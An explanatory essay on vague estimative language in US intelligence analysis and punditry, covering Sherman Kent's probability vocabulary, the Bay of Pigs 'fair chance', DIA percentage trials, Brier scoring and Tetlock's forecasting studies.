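# Vague estimative language in intelligence analysis and punditry, and its lessons for supervising AI

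## What makes a forecast possible to check

Vague estimative language is wording that signals doubt about a claim but leaves open how likely the claim is, such as "a serious possibility of war", "a fair chance of recession" or "the regime could fall". US intelligence agencies have long written this way in National Intelligence Estimates, their formal joint judgments on major questions, and pundits talk this way on television. Analysts have argued over the practice since at least 1964, when Sherman Kent, a founder of the American estimating system, wrote an essay about it. People who train and grade AI systems now face a similar problem, because a vague answer is hard to mark wrong.

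Readers mostly cannot find out whether a vague forecast is good or bad, because almost any outcome fits the words. The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs forecasting tournaments, which rank people by the accuracy of their numeric forecasts. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), he described pundits who say dramatic things but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood.

### One forecast, repaired

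A forecast that others can check needs a defined event, a deadline, a probability, and a rule for deciding what happened. Here is an invented one, about an invented country, that has none of them:

> Many observers fear that unless the pension talks make progress, the government of Norland could face a serious crisis.

A columnist could claim this sentence was right after almost any outcome. The columnist has to fill six gaps before anyone can score it.

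A forecast needs an owner. A columnist who writes "many observers fear" attributes the claim to no one in particular. If the feared event doesn't happen that year, the columnist can claim to have only reported other people's worries. Writing "in my view" makes the forecast the columnist's own.

A forecast can be checked only if the event it predicts is clearly defined. A "serious crisis" in Norland might be a lost vote, a week of strikes or the fall of the cabinet, while "the prime minister will leave office" is specific enough to check. Real estimates can be just as vague. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser read 379 declassified NIEs, including one from 1964 that warned of a "significant" and growing threat to U-2 spy planes. Their paper *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012) points out that reasonable people can disagree about what "significant"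 means. Adding a number does not help if the event stays vague. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on how experts advise decision-makers, gives the example of a 70 percent chance of rain. People have a feeling for 70 percent, but many are unsure whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station, which is the meaning used in the United States.

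The repaired claim includes a deadline, "before 1 October 2027", because every prime minister leaves office eventually. Without a date, the claim would be bound to come true.

The "if" in the columnist's forecast needs its own event and date, such as "the government and the unions have signed no pension agreement by 31 March 2027". Otherwise, if the government survives, the columnist can say that the talks did make some progress and so the condition was not met. If the two sides sign an agreement by that date, the forecast is void and earns no score. A forecaster who always picks conditions that are not met will therefore have no track record.

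**The probability.** "Could" can describe a 2 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. Words of estimative probability, such as "probably" or "almost certain", are more specific but still cover a range of probabilities. Estimative verbs, such as "we judge" and "we assess", mark a statement as uncertain without indicating how uncertain it is. When pressed for a number, the columnist settles on 60 percent.

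Someone has to decide in advance what would count as a forecast coming true. If the forecast is about when the prime minister will leave office, for example, they need to settle whether she has left if she resigns on 20 September but stays on as caretaker until November.

> If the government and the unions of Norland have not signed a pension agreement by 31 March 2027, I think there is a 60 percent chance that the prime minister will leave office before 1 October 2027. She will count as having left office on the day the official gazette prints her successor's appointment.

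The new version is clumsier and covers less. A crisis that wrecks the government's programme but leaves the prime minister in place would count as a miss. Forecasters can cover such outcomes by writing several specific forecasts, though this takes more work than writing one vague warning.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive that governs American intelligence analysis, requires much of this. It tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, on the ground that clear meaning lets others assess accuracy. It does not require a rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, and such rules can cause disputes even when everything else is in place. Traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events, had staked more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela in 2026. In January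 American forces seized the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Quartz reported that the company ruled this was not an invasion, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and that some users accused it of redefining words after the fact. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute in June over a much larger bet. The contract called for "permanent" peace, but the agreement with Iran was an interim one. In both cases, the written rule at least narrowed the dispute to a phrase that everyone could see.

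### Keeping score

Once a rule has settled the outcome, the forecast belongs to a resolved question and anybody can score it. The most common measure comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, squaring it, and averaging over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

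Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. On the Norland forecast, the columnist scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the prime minister goes and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if she stays. Somebody who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double those in use today.)

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if the true chance is 60 percent |
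|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 100 percent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The constant score of 0.25 is a useful benchmark, and people often do worse. According to Hamilton College's account of a talk Friedman gave there, 85 percent of people would at first have done better by flipping a coin, but they improve with feedback.

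If the prime minister stays, the columnist's score of 0.36 may reflect poor judgment or bad luck, and that one case can't show which. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who says he has a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The standard way to judge such forecasts is to collect all the battles to which generals gave a 70 percent chance of victory and count how many they won. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. Any other number is, as Issues in Science and Technology puts it, "something of a hedge" until it can be judged alongside many other forecasts.

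*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. American rain forecasters are well calibrated. When they say 70 percent, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and found that they were poorly calibrated. Statements they thought 90 percent likely to be true were true 58 percent of the time. The survey measured officials' intuition, not their agencies' finished reports, which many more people work on.

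*Informativeness* is how far forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the varied forecasts in the example got a better score of about 0.095. Forecasts can also be informative but poorly calibrated. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when it was below 20 percent. The stated chances were too high, but rain was more common when they were higher, so a reader who knew the record could have corrected for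 the error.

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they actually believe. Plausible scores often fail this test. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks it 60 percent likely that Bashar al-Assad will keep power in Syria through the year. Suppose her superiors award points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens. She can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points if she reports 60 percent, but 0.6 points if she says Assad is certain to stay, so the scheme rewards overstatement. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an analyst who believes *p* and states *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Brier wanted this property because he knew of forecasters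 who paid more attention to the scoring system than to the weather. However, his rule works only on numerical forecasts, so it can't score a forecaster who writes "may".

### Uncertain, vague, or silent

Uncertainty is a limit on what a person knows, vagueness is a lack of precision in how they word it, and a refusal to answer gives no estimate at all. The three are easy to confuse because they all disappoint a reader who wanted a yes or a no.

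A forecast of "fifty percent" is precise, even though it expresses as much uncertainty as a yes-or-no question allows. Out of a hundred such forecasts on unrelated questions, about fifty should come true. If eighty do, that is too many to put down to luck, and the forecaster was wrong about something. A hundred statements that something "may" happen can't be checked this way, because they are consistent with eighty of the events happening or only five. An official can also be vague without being uncertain, for example by writing that a situation "bears watching" while privately sure that there will be a coup.

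Readers can count how often a forecaster openly says "I have no estimate", but a forecast that something "may" happen hides the lack of an estimate because it looks like an answer.

Most decision theorists think an honest person can always express a belief as a probability, however vague the belief is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe the usual thought experiment. You can win a prize if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, or you can win the same prize by drawing a red marble from an urn with 30 red and 70 black. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's fall is at most 30 percent likely; if you prefer to bet on the fall, you think it is at least 30 percent likely. If the mix of marbles is adjusted until you no longer care which bet you get, the share of red is your probability. A range can be reduced to a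 single number in a similar way. An analyst who finds 40 percent and 80 percent equally plausible is like someone drawing from one of two unmarked urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent, so the overall chance of red is 60 percent.

The resulting number, such as 60 percent, describes the analyst's belief rather than a chance that exists in the world. Many experts who dislike giving probabilities seem to be resisting the claim that such a chance exists. Some hold on principle that probabilities should be frequencies of repeated events, and the fall of a particular leader is not a repeated event. The method also needs a question whose possible answers are known. Friedman and Zeckhauser set aside the case in which nobody can list them.

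### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true or an event will happen. Analytic confidence is how sound the analyst thinks the basis for an estimate of likelihood is. For a fair coin, the likelihood of heads is one in two, and an analyst should have high confidence in that figure because a closer look at the coin would hardly change it. If a coin in a sealed box has either two heads or two tails, and the analyst has no hint as to which, the likelihood of heads is still one in two. But confidence in that figure should be low, because one glance at the coin would change it to 0 or 100 percent.

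The Brier score treats both coins alike, but a decision-maker might not, since it can be worth waiting to look in the box. Similarly, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that an election forecast of "fifty percent" may come from a rigorous study of a tied race or from someone who has not studied the race.

A judgment of high likelihood can also carry low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he could not find the programme's other parts, so he offered the judgment with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush decided against a strike for that reason.

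National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were confused by assessments that gave likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, and the ODNI standards forbid combining them this way. In "We assess with moderate confidence that the programme has not restarted", a reader cannot tell whether "moderate" describes the strength of the evidence or how likely the claim is to be true.

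### What vague wording says about its author

Vague wording makes it hard to blame a forecaster after a surprise. Whoever wrote the first Norland sentence can claim to have seen the crisis coming, or to have never predicted one, and a critic has no definite claim to quote. Tetlock calls vagueness a survival skill for pundits in a world full of surprises. The ODNI standards warn analysts against avoiding difficult judgments to lower the risk of being wrong, which suggests that some have been tempted to do so.

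An author who writes a vague forecast isn't necessarily trying to avoid being checked. "Vagueness is a choice", Friedman told his Hamilton audience, but people choose it for many reasons. According to Issues in Science and Technology, some experts think that a number would convey more precision than their evidence warrants. Others assume that their doubts go without saying, expect the audience to misread a probability, or never learned to produce one. Some fear criticism, but it would be hard to distinguish that motive from the others by reading the forecast alone.

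Vagueness can also hurt the person who uses it. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts how likely it was that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years, meaning through at least two generations of infection. Most said about 10 percent. Respondents put the death rate at 15 percent, so that was reason enough for alarm, but the 10 percent estimate never appeared in the extensive press coverage. No pandemic came. Officials who had sounded as if they meant 70 percent could then look like alarmists, and they had no number on record to point to in their defense.

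So the wording alone is weak evidence of motive. Better evidence would be, for instance, whether the same person readily gives a number when asked in private.

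## Sherman Kent and the agencies' first attempts at odds, 1951–1979

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued NIE 29-51, an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow, and the Soviet satellites on his borders were building up their armies. NIE 29-51 concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". One of the people responsible for the estimate was Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had joined the CIA a few months earlier as deputy head of its new Office of National Estimates.

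A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" stood for. In his 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put them at 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, which had presided over the text. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

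The drafters had agreed on the wording but not on the odds it expressed. About twenty specialists had worked on the text, and a committee of agency heads had reviewed and approved it. None of them noticed the disagreement, because each could read his own figure into the phrase. This shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department did. The Board had been issuing estimates for five months, and he wondered whether its members had only seemed to agree on the others too.

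A 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951) said only that the possibility of an attack on Yugoslavia "cannot be overlooked". According to the draft, Moscow would not risk a world war just to get rid of Tito, but if it had decided to risk one anyway, it might well begin with Yugoslavia. The chance of an attack therefore depended heavily on the chance that Moscow would accept a general war, but the draft gave no odds for that. Two readers could accept the whole argument and still disagree widely about how likely an attack was.

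No attack came, so the Board member who put the odds at 20 percent would have received a Brier score of 0.04 and the one who put them at 80 percent would have received 0.64, but nobody could score the phrase they had both approved.

### Five terms for the odds

Kent's one solid ally on the Board was Maxwell Foster, a lawyer who always wore his hat indoors. The two of them tried to fix a vocabulary. They began with eleven words and phrases and attached odds to each, but soon saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. On the second try they started from the numbers and kept five grades. This is Kent's table, with the ranges worked out from his margins:

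| Likelihood | Give or take about | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | – | Certainty | – |
| 93 percent | 6 | Almost certain | 87–99 |
| 75 percent | 12 | Probable | 63–87 |
| 50 percent | 10 | Chances about even | 40–60 |
| 30 percent | 10 | Probably not | 20–40 |
| 7 percent | 5 | Almost certainly not | 2–12 |
| 0 percent | – | Impossibility | – |

The table has no term for a likelihood between 12 and 20 percent, such as one chance in six, or between 60 and 63 percent. Kent's explanations also don't match the table exactly. In a note to readers of estimates, he wrote that "unlikely" means about one chance in four, but he also listed it as a synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30 percent. In the same note, he wrote that something "almost certain" not to happen has a chance of "say five percent or less", while the table allows up to 12 percent.

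These faults are small compared with the problem the scheme was meant to fix. Kent's widest term, "probable", spans 24 percentage points, while the Board's readings of "serious possibility" had spanned 60. If the Board had used the table in 1951, Kent could only just have proposed "probable", and his colleague at 20 percent would have wanted "probably not". They would have had to argue it out before the estimate was printed, which seems more valuable than getting the boundaries exactly right.

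Kent also tried to give odds to estimative verbs by listing "we believe" and "we estimate" as synonyms for "probable", which, like "likely", meant a 75 percent chance. This causes trouble when somebody writes "we believe it likely". Multiplying the two chances gives 56 percent, when the writer surely meant 75. Kent would have ruled that only "likely" counts and that the verb is there out of modesty. But then "we believe" means 75 percent when it stands alone and nothing when it stands next to another term, which is a lot to expect a reader to know.

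Some colleagues liked the chart. CIA officers showed it on slides at the war colleges, and a few estimates offices pasted it on their walls. Others laughed at it or never looked at it. Foster left early on, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and took to nagging his associates instead. He doubted that anyone could have enforced one, because the director of central intelligence presided over the final review and no one was likely to refuse his revisions.

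Even people who wanted fixed terms defined them differently. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". Researchers on one project described certain military units as "firm" and admitted under questioning that they meant 90 to 95 percent.

### "Possible", with nothing added

The first rule Kent and Foster settled on was that analysts could call something "possible", a word with no odds of its own in the table, but could never modify the word. This ruled out "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "just possible".

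Kent wanted "possible" left unmodified because some dangers matter enough to report even when the evidence gives no grounds for odds. Foreign governments make decisions in secret and plan deceptions, and sometimes they haven't yet decided anything. An analyst can then honestly write only that the event is neither certain nor impossible. "Possible" on its own conveys this, and may prompt the reader to plan for the event. Where there are grounds for odds, the analyst should give them. It is possible for a three-legged horse to win a race, but anyone who has seen the horse can give a better estimate than "possible". Once writers add adjectives to the word, it begins to suggest odds, and the reader can no longer tell whether the analyst had grounds for them.

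Under this rule, an analyst who writes "possible" without a modifier is openly admitting to having no estimate. Readers could count these admissions, but only if they knew the rule. Kent conceded that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low probability, below 40 or 30 or 20 percent. His approved synonyms were "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps", and hardly anyone reads those as technical terms. He also worried that analysts would make the word less informative by calling too many trivial things possible.

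A decision theorist would add that analysts always have some probability in mind, and that asking them to choose between bets would reveal it. But that number might rest on almost nothing, and the agencies had no standard way to tell readers so. In his 2026 history, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, James Marchio, a longtime evaluator of intelligence reports, found little evidence that analysts used explicit levels of confidence before 2002. An analyst who wrote "30 percent" in 1964 could not easily have added that it was a guess, so Kent's use of "possible" on its own was defensible.

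### The poets

Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and he admitted that he meant "poets" to be somewhat disapproving. The poets' case survives largely in his account, but he described it at some length.

The poets thought that a writer speculating about human affairs could convey a broad general sense and not much more. One of them told Kent that he was no mathematician and was closer to the sociologists, who define words artificially to give language "a bogus precision". The poets also wanted to keep the loose phrases of conversation. Kent's example is a sentence about what Khrushchev "may well" have had in the back of his mind. The poets argued that nobody could have had the evidence to write "probably" there, and that a writer who did so would look silly, but that the sentence would lose something without the "well". Kent replied that it would lose a hint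 about the odds, and that the writer was giving odds while pretending not to. The poets told him to try writing something without fudging anything.

The poets' best argument was that many readers of estimates were poets too. A writer could choose "probable" with care and still have it read loosely, whereas a general impression might get through. Kent saw the truth in this but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

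This argument is strong against giving ordinary words private definitions. It is weaker against plain numbers, which need no glossary, but Kent was not proposing to put percentages in the text. The argument also doesn't address the half of the problem that had shaken Kent most, which was that the writers had misunderstood each other in 1951. A shared table could have helped them even if no reader ever consulted it.

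### The lurking weasel

In the section of the essay headed "The Lurking Weasel", Kent wrote that most estimates are difficult but possible, and that people hate making them. He thought analysts therefore look, "consciously or subconsciously", for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility", or at least distances them from the judgment.

Kent's first example of vague wording was "serious possibility". He also listed "appears", "seems", "suggests" and "indicates", which don't show who is making the judgment and usually don't show why. "Reportedly" was worse, because analysts could use it to pass on a report without judging its worth, even though they knew that the reports on their desks ranged from near-certain truth to near-certain nonsense. He also disliked "the Soviets probably fear that such and such will happen". He thought it meant that the Soviets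 had estimated the consequences and found them bad, so the analyst was presenting the estimate as theirs instead of making his own.

In the key sentence of NIE 29-51, the authors "believe" that military preparations "indicate" that an attack "should be considered" a serious possibility. Anyone who wanted to hold them to a claim would first have to work through each of these hedges.

Even so, Kent's charge of evasion fits poorly with his own story about Yugoslavia. When he asked the Board members for their odds, each gave a figure, and people who are dodging a judgment don't usually produce it as soon as a colleague asks. Each man seems to have thought he had already stated his view, in a phrase loose enough for all of them to approve. Vague words can help a committee agree even when nobody on it is trying to hide. Kent had watched these habits for almost fourteen years and was probably right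 that evasion was common, but he offered no count of cases and no way to tell an evasive "serious possibility" from a careless one.

Kent also blamed the customers. By convention, analysts could not write "It is impossible to estimate such and such." If they tried, their superiors asked what they were being paid for. Some officials mixed flattery with blackmail. One might say that he needed the number and type of Chinese long-range missiles for mid-1970, that the analysts were the experts, and that it would be a pity to have to get the figures from people who knew less.

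The analysts usually gave in and then tried to stay honest. Some wrote that a trend would continue "only if" various things happened, but gave no odds for those conditions. Others dropped the word "estimate" and called their figures "intelligence assumptions for planning". On one set of tables, about how a foreign power might divide up a future stock of nuclear material, they overprinted a warning in red in case someone separated the tables from the text. NIE 29-51 opened by admitting that it was "impossible to determine" what the Kremlin was likely to do, and then went on to the serious possibility anyway.

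Keith Clark, who ran the estimates staff, advised his colleagues in 1967 to admit ignorance even if it irritated a practical reader. Marchio quotes him as saying that "in the long run it is better to annoy than to con him." But when customers refuse to accept "we can't estimate this," evasion is harder to spot, because analysts who can't judge and analysts who would rather not both have to write something, and they are likely to write the same thing.

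### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Early in 1961 the CIA was preparing to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to start the overthrow of Fidel Castro. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, a military evaluation. They listed several shortcomings and wrote that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success".

*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) traces how officials understood and used that phrase. The officer who wrote the report, Brigadier General David Gray, later told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. He had meant "fair" as a warning, the way a C on a test is "fair". McNamara recalled taking it as a warning. The commandant of the Marine Corps, David Shoup, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in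 their briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the invasion collapsed in April, he complained that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work".

The three-in-ten figure comes from an interview fifteen years later, with a man who knew how things had turned out and regretted not having insisted on numbers. Some evidence from the time makes it plausible. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, notes from an official inquiry in May 1961, McNamara called the operation "marginal" and said he had understood the chance of popular uprisings to be four or five in ten. The Chiefs had written that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable uprising or on substantial follow-on forces. Without those forces, the chance of success could not be higher than the chance of an uprising, and the other ways the operation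 could fail would make it lower.

The Joint Chiefs also set no date for "ultimate success" and did not define it. Just before that sentence, they had given a "favorable assessment" of the chance of *initial* military success, which a hurried reader could easily apply to the whole plan. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, written by historians long afterwards, makes the fair chance conditional on significant local support within the first two days. The Joint Chiefs' sentence does not include this condition, so anyone who quoted it alone left out the need for an uprising.

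The plan also changed after the Chiefs assessed it, and the exiles landed at Zapata, on the Bay of Pigs, instead of near the town of Trinidad. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, told the inquiry that his staff could not have had the Zapata plan for more than 48 hours. He said that when he heard the troops would escape through the swamps if things went badly, he felt that "this had less than a fair chance of success". The notes don't make clear whether he meant the escape or the whole operation.

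In Kent's table, a 30 percent chance is "probably not". Kent had worried that calling a 30 percent chance of something dangerous "improbable" could lead readers to ignore it. But for a plan with a 30 percent chance of success, the negative wording would have been useful, because nobody could have quoted "this plan will probably not succeed" in a briefing paper meant to promote it.

Clearer wording might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara read "fair chance" as a warning and supported the plan anyway. He told the inquiry that bringing the exiles back to the United States would have made the country look unwilling to fight communism, and that there might never be another chance to remove Castro without using Americans. So the vague phrase probably explains Kennedy's surprise better than it explains the government's decision. McNamara proposed making decisions only on the basis of written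 documents, although "fair chance" had appeared in one.

### Smith's failed tally

If readers can't tell what an estimate means, they can't tell how good it was. Audiences at training courses kept asking Abbot Smith, one of Kent's fellow estimators, how often the estimates had been right. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith (1969) explains that he had once tried to count the right and wrong judgments and calculate the share that were right, but had found that it could not be done.

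The agencies had issued some 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 judgments. Most of these were so easy that a success rate of 95 percent would have meant little. Smith compared it to the average of a major-league team playing on a sandlot. Evaluators could score only the important judgments, but people would disagree about which ones were important. For example, a 1958 clause assuming no change in Soviet relations with China would have passed as background at the time but would later have ranked among the worst errors.

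Other judgments could not be checked. Analysts might write that a foreign leader was "in serious trouble" and never learn whether he had been. Or they might predict how other countries would respond to a move that the United States then never made.

The vocabulary got in the way as well. An analyst who writes that something is "possible" is right if it happens, and Smith doubted that this always deserved credit, since so many things are possible. If the word was "probably" and nothing happened, he wondered whether to mark the analyst 60 percent wrong. The right mark might be 100 percent wrong, if it turned out that there had never been a real chance. Or the analyst might have been entirely right, if American officials had read the estimate and prevented the event. (Smith was following what he took to be Kent's rules, but at 60 percent his "probably" falls below Kent's range for "probable",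 which starts at 63.)

Using numbers resolves some of these puzzles. A hundred forecasts of 60 percent can be judged together, so nobody has to decide how wrong a single one was. Smith's result was about the estimates as they had been written. The problem he raised about prevented events is harder, and it applies equally to numeric forecasts. He also argued that a long paper can convey its message through its weight and tone, so it could be basically right despite many wrong statements, or basically wrong despite many right ones.

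His example of this was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. Smith noted that the estimate never stated that the Soviets would "probably" not do so, but gave the unmistakable impression that they probably would not. American reconnaissance found the missiles in October. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the estimate had ruled them out "without reservation". Smith thought the analysts might as well have followed Kent's advice and called the deployment improbable, because they took the full blame anyway. As Donald Steury points out in his introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), Kent himself headed the Board at the time and took part in the discussions, so his awareness of evasive wording evidently did not keep it out of the estimate.

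In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd attacked the agencies' record in a speech, and Smith answered him point by point. Dodd said they had failed to predict the Soviet hydrogen bomb accurately. Smith replied that an estimate of 18 August 1953 had warned that a test might come at any time. The Soviets had carried one out a few days earlier, and he conceded that this could be seen as either good or bad. He also noted that analysts had called the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia possible, though they had not called them likely.

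Some of his evidence was firmer, including a 1965 forecast that the Soviets would probably build a new class of missile submarine. But much of it was statements about what the Soviets "could" do or what was "possible", which he had said earlier in the article were not judgments of probability. He knew that a hostile critic could list many errors and a friendly one many successes, and that this would settle nothing.

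### The weatherman's percentages

The next push for numbers came from the people who used intelligence. In November 1971 President Nixon, unhappy with the intelligence he was getting, ordered improvements and set up a National Security Council committee to represent its users. Andrew Marshall, who worked for Henry Kissinger on that committee, wrote to the agencies in June 1973 that their ways of conveying uncertainty were unsatisfactory. According to Marchio, an official on the intelligence staff commented that they had been discussing the matter for more than ten years, with results that were "not thus far impressive".

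Most of the pressure came from the Pentagon, where Robert Ellsworth, later deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman were tired of reading phrases like "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, responded politely but slowly. He agreed that the problem was real but doubted that anyone could solve it completely, and he thought that different subjects, such as missile accuracy and political forecasts, needed different methods. When the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) offered to chair a group on the question, he declined to create one but encouraged the agency to continue its own work.

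The CIA's political researchers also experimented with Bayesian analysis, a way of revising the odds as new evidence comes in. They reported in a June 1975 handbook that analysts who were used to words switched to numbers fairly easily.

The DIA went furthest. Its director, General Daniel Graham, had worked under Kent and had Kent's table printed inside the covers of the agency's estimates. The 1975 version left no gaps between the ranges. "Probable" now began at 60 percent, and "improbable" ran from 10 to 40. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) takes its title from a remark by General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in 1976. Wilson recalled that the usual terms had frustrated both him and Graham. The two generals thought their analysts should be able to give numbers if weather forecasters could.

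In January 1976 the DIA began a trial of printing percentages beside the judgments in some of its regular reports. It added a letter, A, B or C, for the analyst's confidence in the source material. This was an early attempt to separate likelihood from confidence in the evidence, a distinction that the official word scales of the 2000s would take up again. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers of its Defense Intelligence Notices, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and started giving percentages for all major judgments in the Notices.

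Only one in six people answered the survey, and they may have been the ones who liked the idea. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the agency's judgment and made briefings more credible. Nobody had shown that this added confidence was warranted. The survey measured whether readers liked the percentages, and Marchio describes no test of their calibration.

That is also the weak point in Wilson's comparison with weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether it rained and can do this hundreds of times a year on the same question. Don Mathis, who wrote Defense Intelligence Notices in those years, told Marchio that the percentages "did not always work well". He blamed this partly on poor training and partly on the DIA's failure to track consistently how accurate its judgments were.

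The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably in some form for about two years after that. In 1978 a budget office report on customer satisfaction noted praise from Pentagon readers. The DIA's head of production thought that giving even crude numbers made analysts consider alternatives and how likely each one was. By early 1979, Marchio reports, 210 people had taken a course in statistics for analysts and managers, 134 of them from the DIA and 44 from the CIA. One of the CIA graduates found no support back at his office for applying the course to political analysis.

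Marchio has found no document explaining why the experiment ended, but he gives several likely reasons. It lost its sponsors when the National Security Council committee was abolished in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson left that August. Wilson's successor, General Eugene Tighe, had earlier doubted that stating uncertainties explicitly "could be done or would be useful". Several of the analysts involved feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. The agencies were also busy with congressional investigations and budget cuts, and then with Iran and Afghanistan.

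Demand for numerical odds may also have been weaker than the Pentagon's complaints suggested. A CIA study of April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little concern about words like "probably" and "likely", though interviewees admitted that these did not mean the same thing to every reader. None of them cited the numerical experiments as an example to follow. This doesn't flatly contradict the DIA's survey, which had gone to defense readers who had the percentages in front of them. But readers' satisfaction is weak evidence that they understood the words as analysts meant them. The State Department's planners had presumably been content with "serious possibility" until their chairman happened to ask Kent what it meant.

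The departure of its sponsors probably best explains why the trial lapsed. Arguments about false precision were already familiar when it began and had not prevented it. Once the people asking for numbers had left, analysts had little reason to keep supplying them. Stansfield Turner, the new director of central intelligence, wrote in December 1978 in favor of using probabilities in national estimates, "no matter how subjective", but most estimates still used words. Four years later an intelligence officer sent Kent's essay to the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which by then oversaw the estimates. He remarked in his covering note that the poets, Kent's name for analysts who resisted numerical odds, seemed to be on top again.

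## Pundits' predictions put to the test, 1984–2026

Abbot Smith could not score the CIA's estimates because people disagreed about what many of the estimates had predicted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by writing the questions himself. Between 1984 and 2003 he asked experts what would happen in politics and economics, and he accepted only numerical answers. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

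Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. *Who is good?*, an article he co-wrote, describes them as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The blogger ayjay (2010) quotes an account of some of the questions they were asked, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would secede from Canada.

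A typical question offered three possible answers, and the expert divided ten points among them. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Any growth figure falls into one of these bands, so experts could not later fall back on a vague claim such as "disappointing" growth. Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts. *Who is good?* puts the total at almost 28,000, probably because it counts each three-part answer once.

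When a question has three possible answers, someone who knows nothing can put a third on each and get a Brier score of 0.22, averaged over the three. An expert who puts 80 percent on one answer and 10 percent on each of the others scores 0.02 if the favorite is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The expert will average better than 0.22 only if the favorites are right at least 57 percent of the time.

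The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, in large part because of overconfidence. According to Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, optimists gave rosy outcomes a 65 percent chance, but only 15 percent of them happened. Pessimists gave bleak outcomes a 70 percent chance, but only 12 percent happened. If the optimists had said "one in three" every time, their Brier score on the rosy outcomes would have improved from about 0.38 to 0.16.

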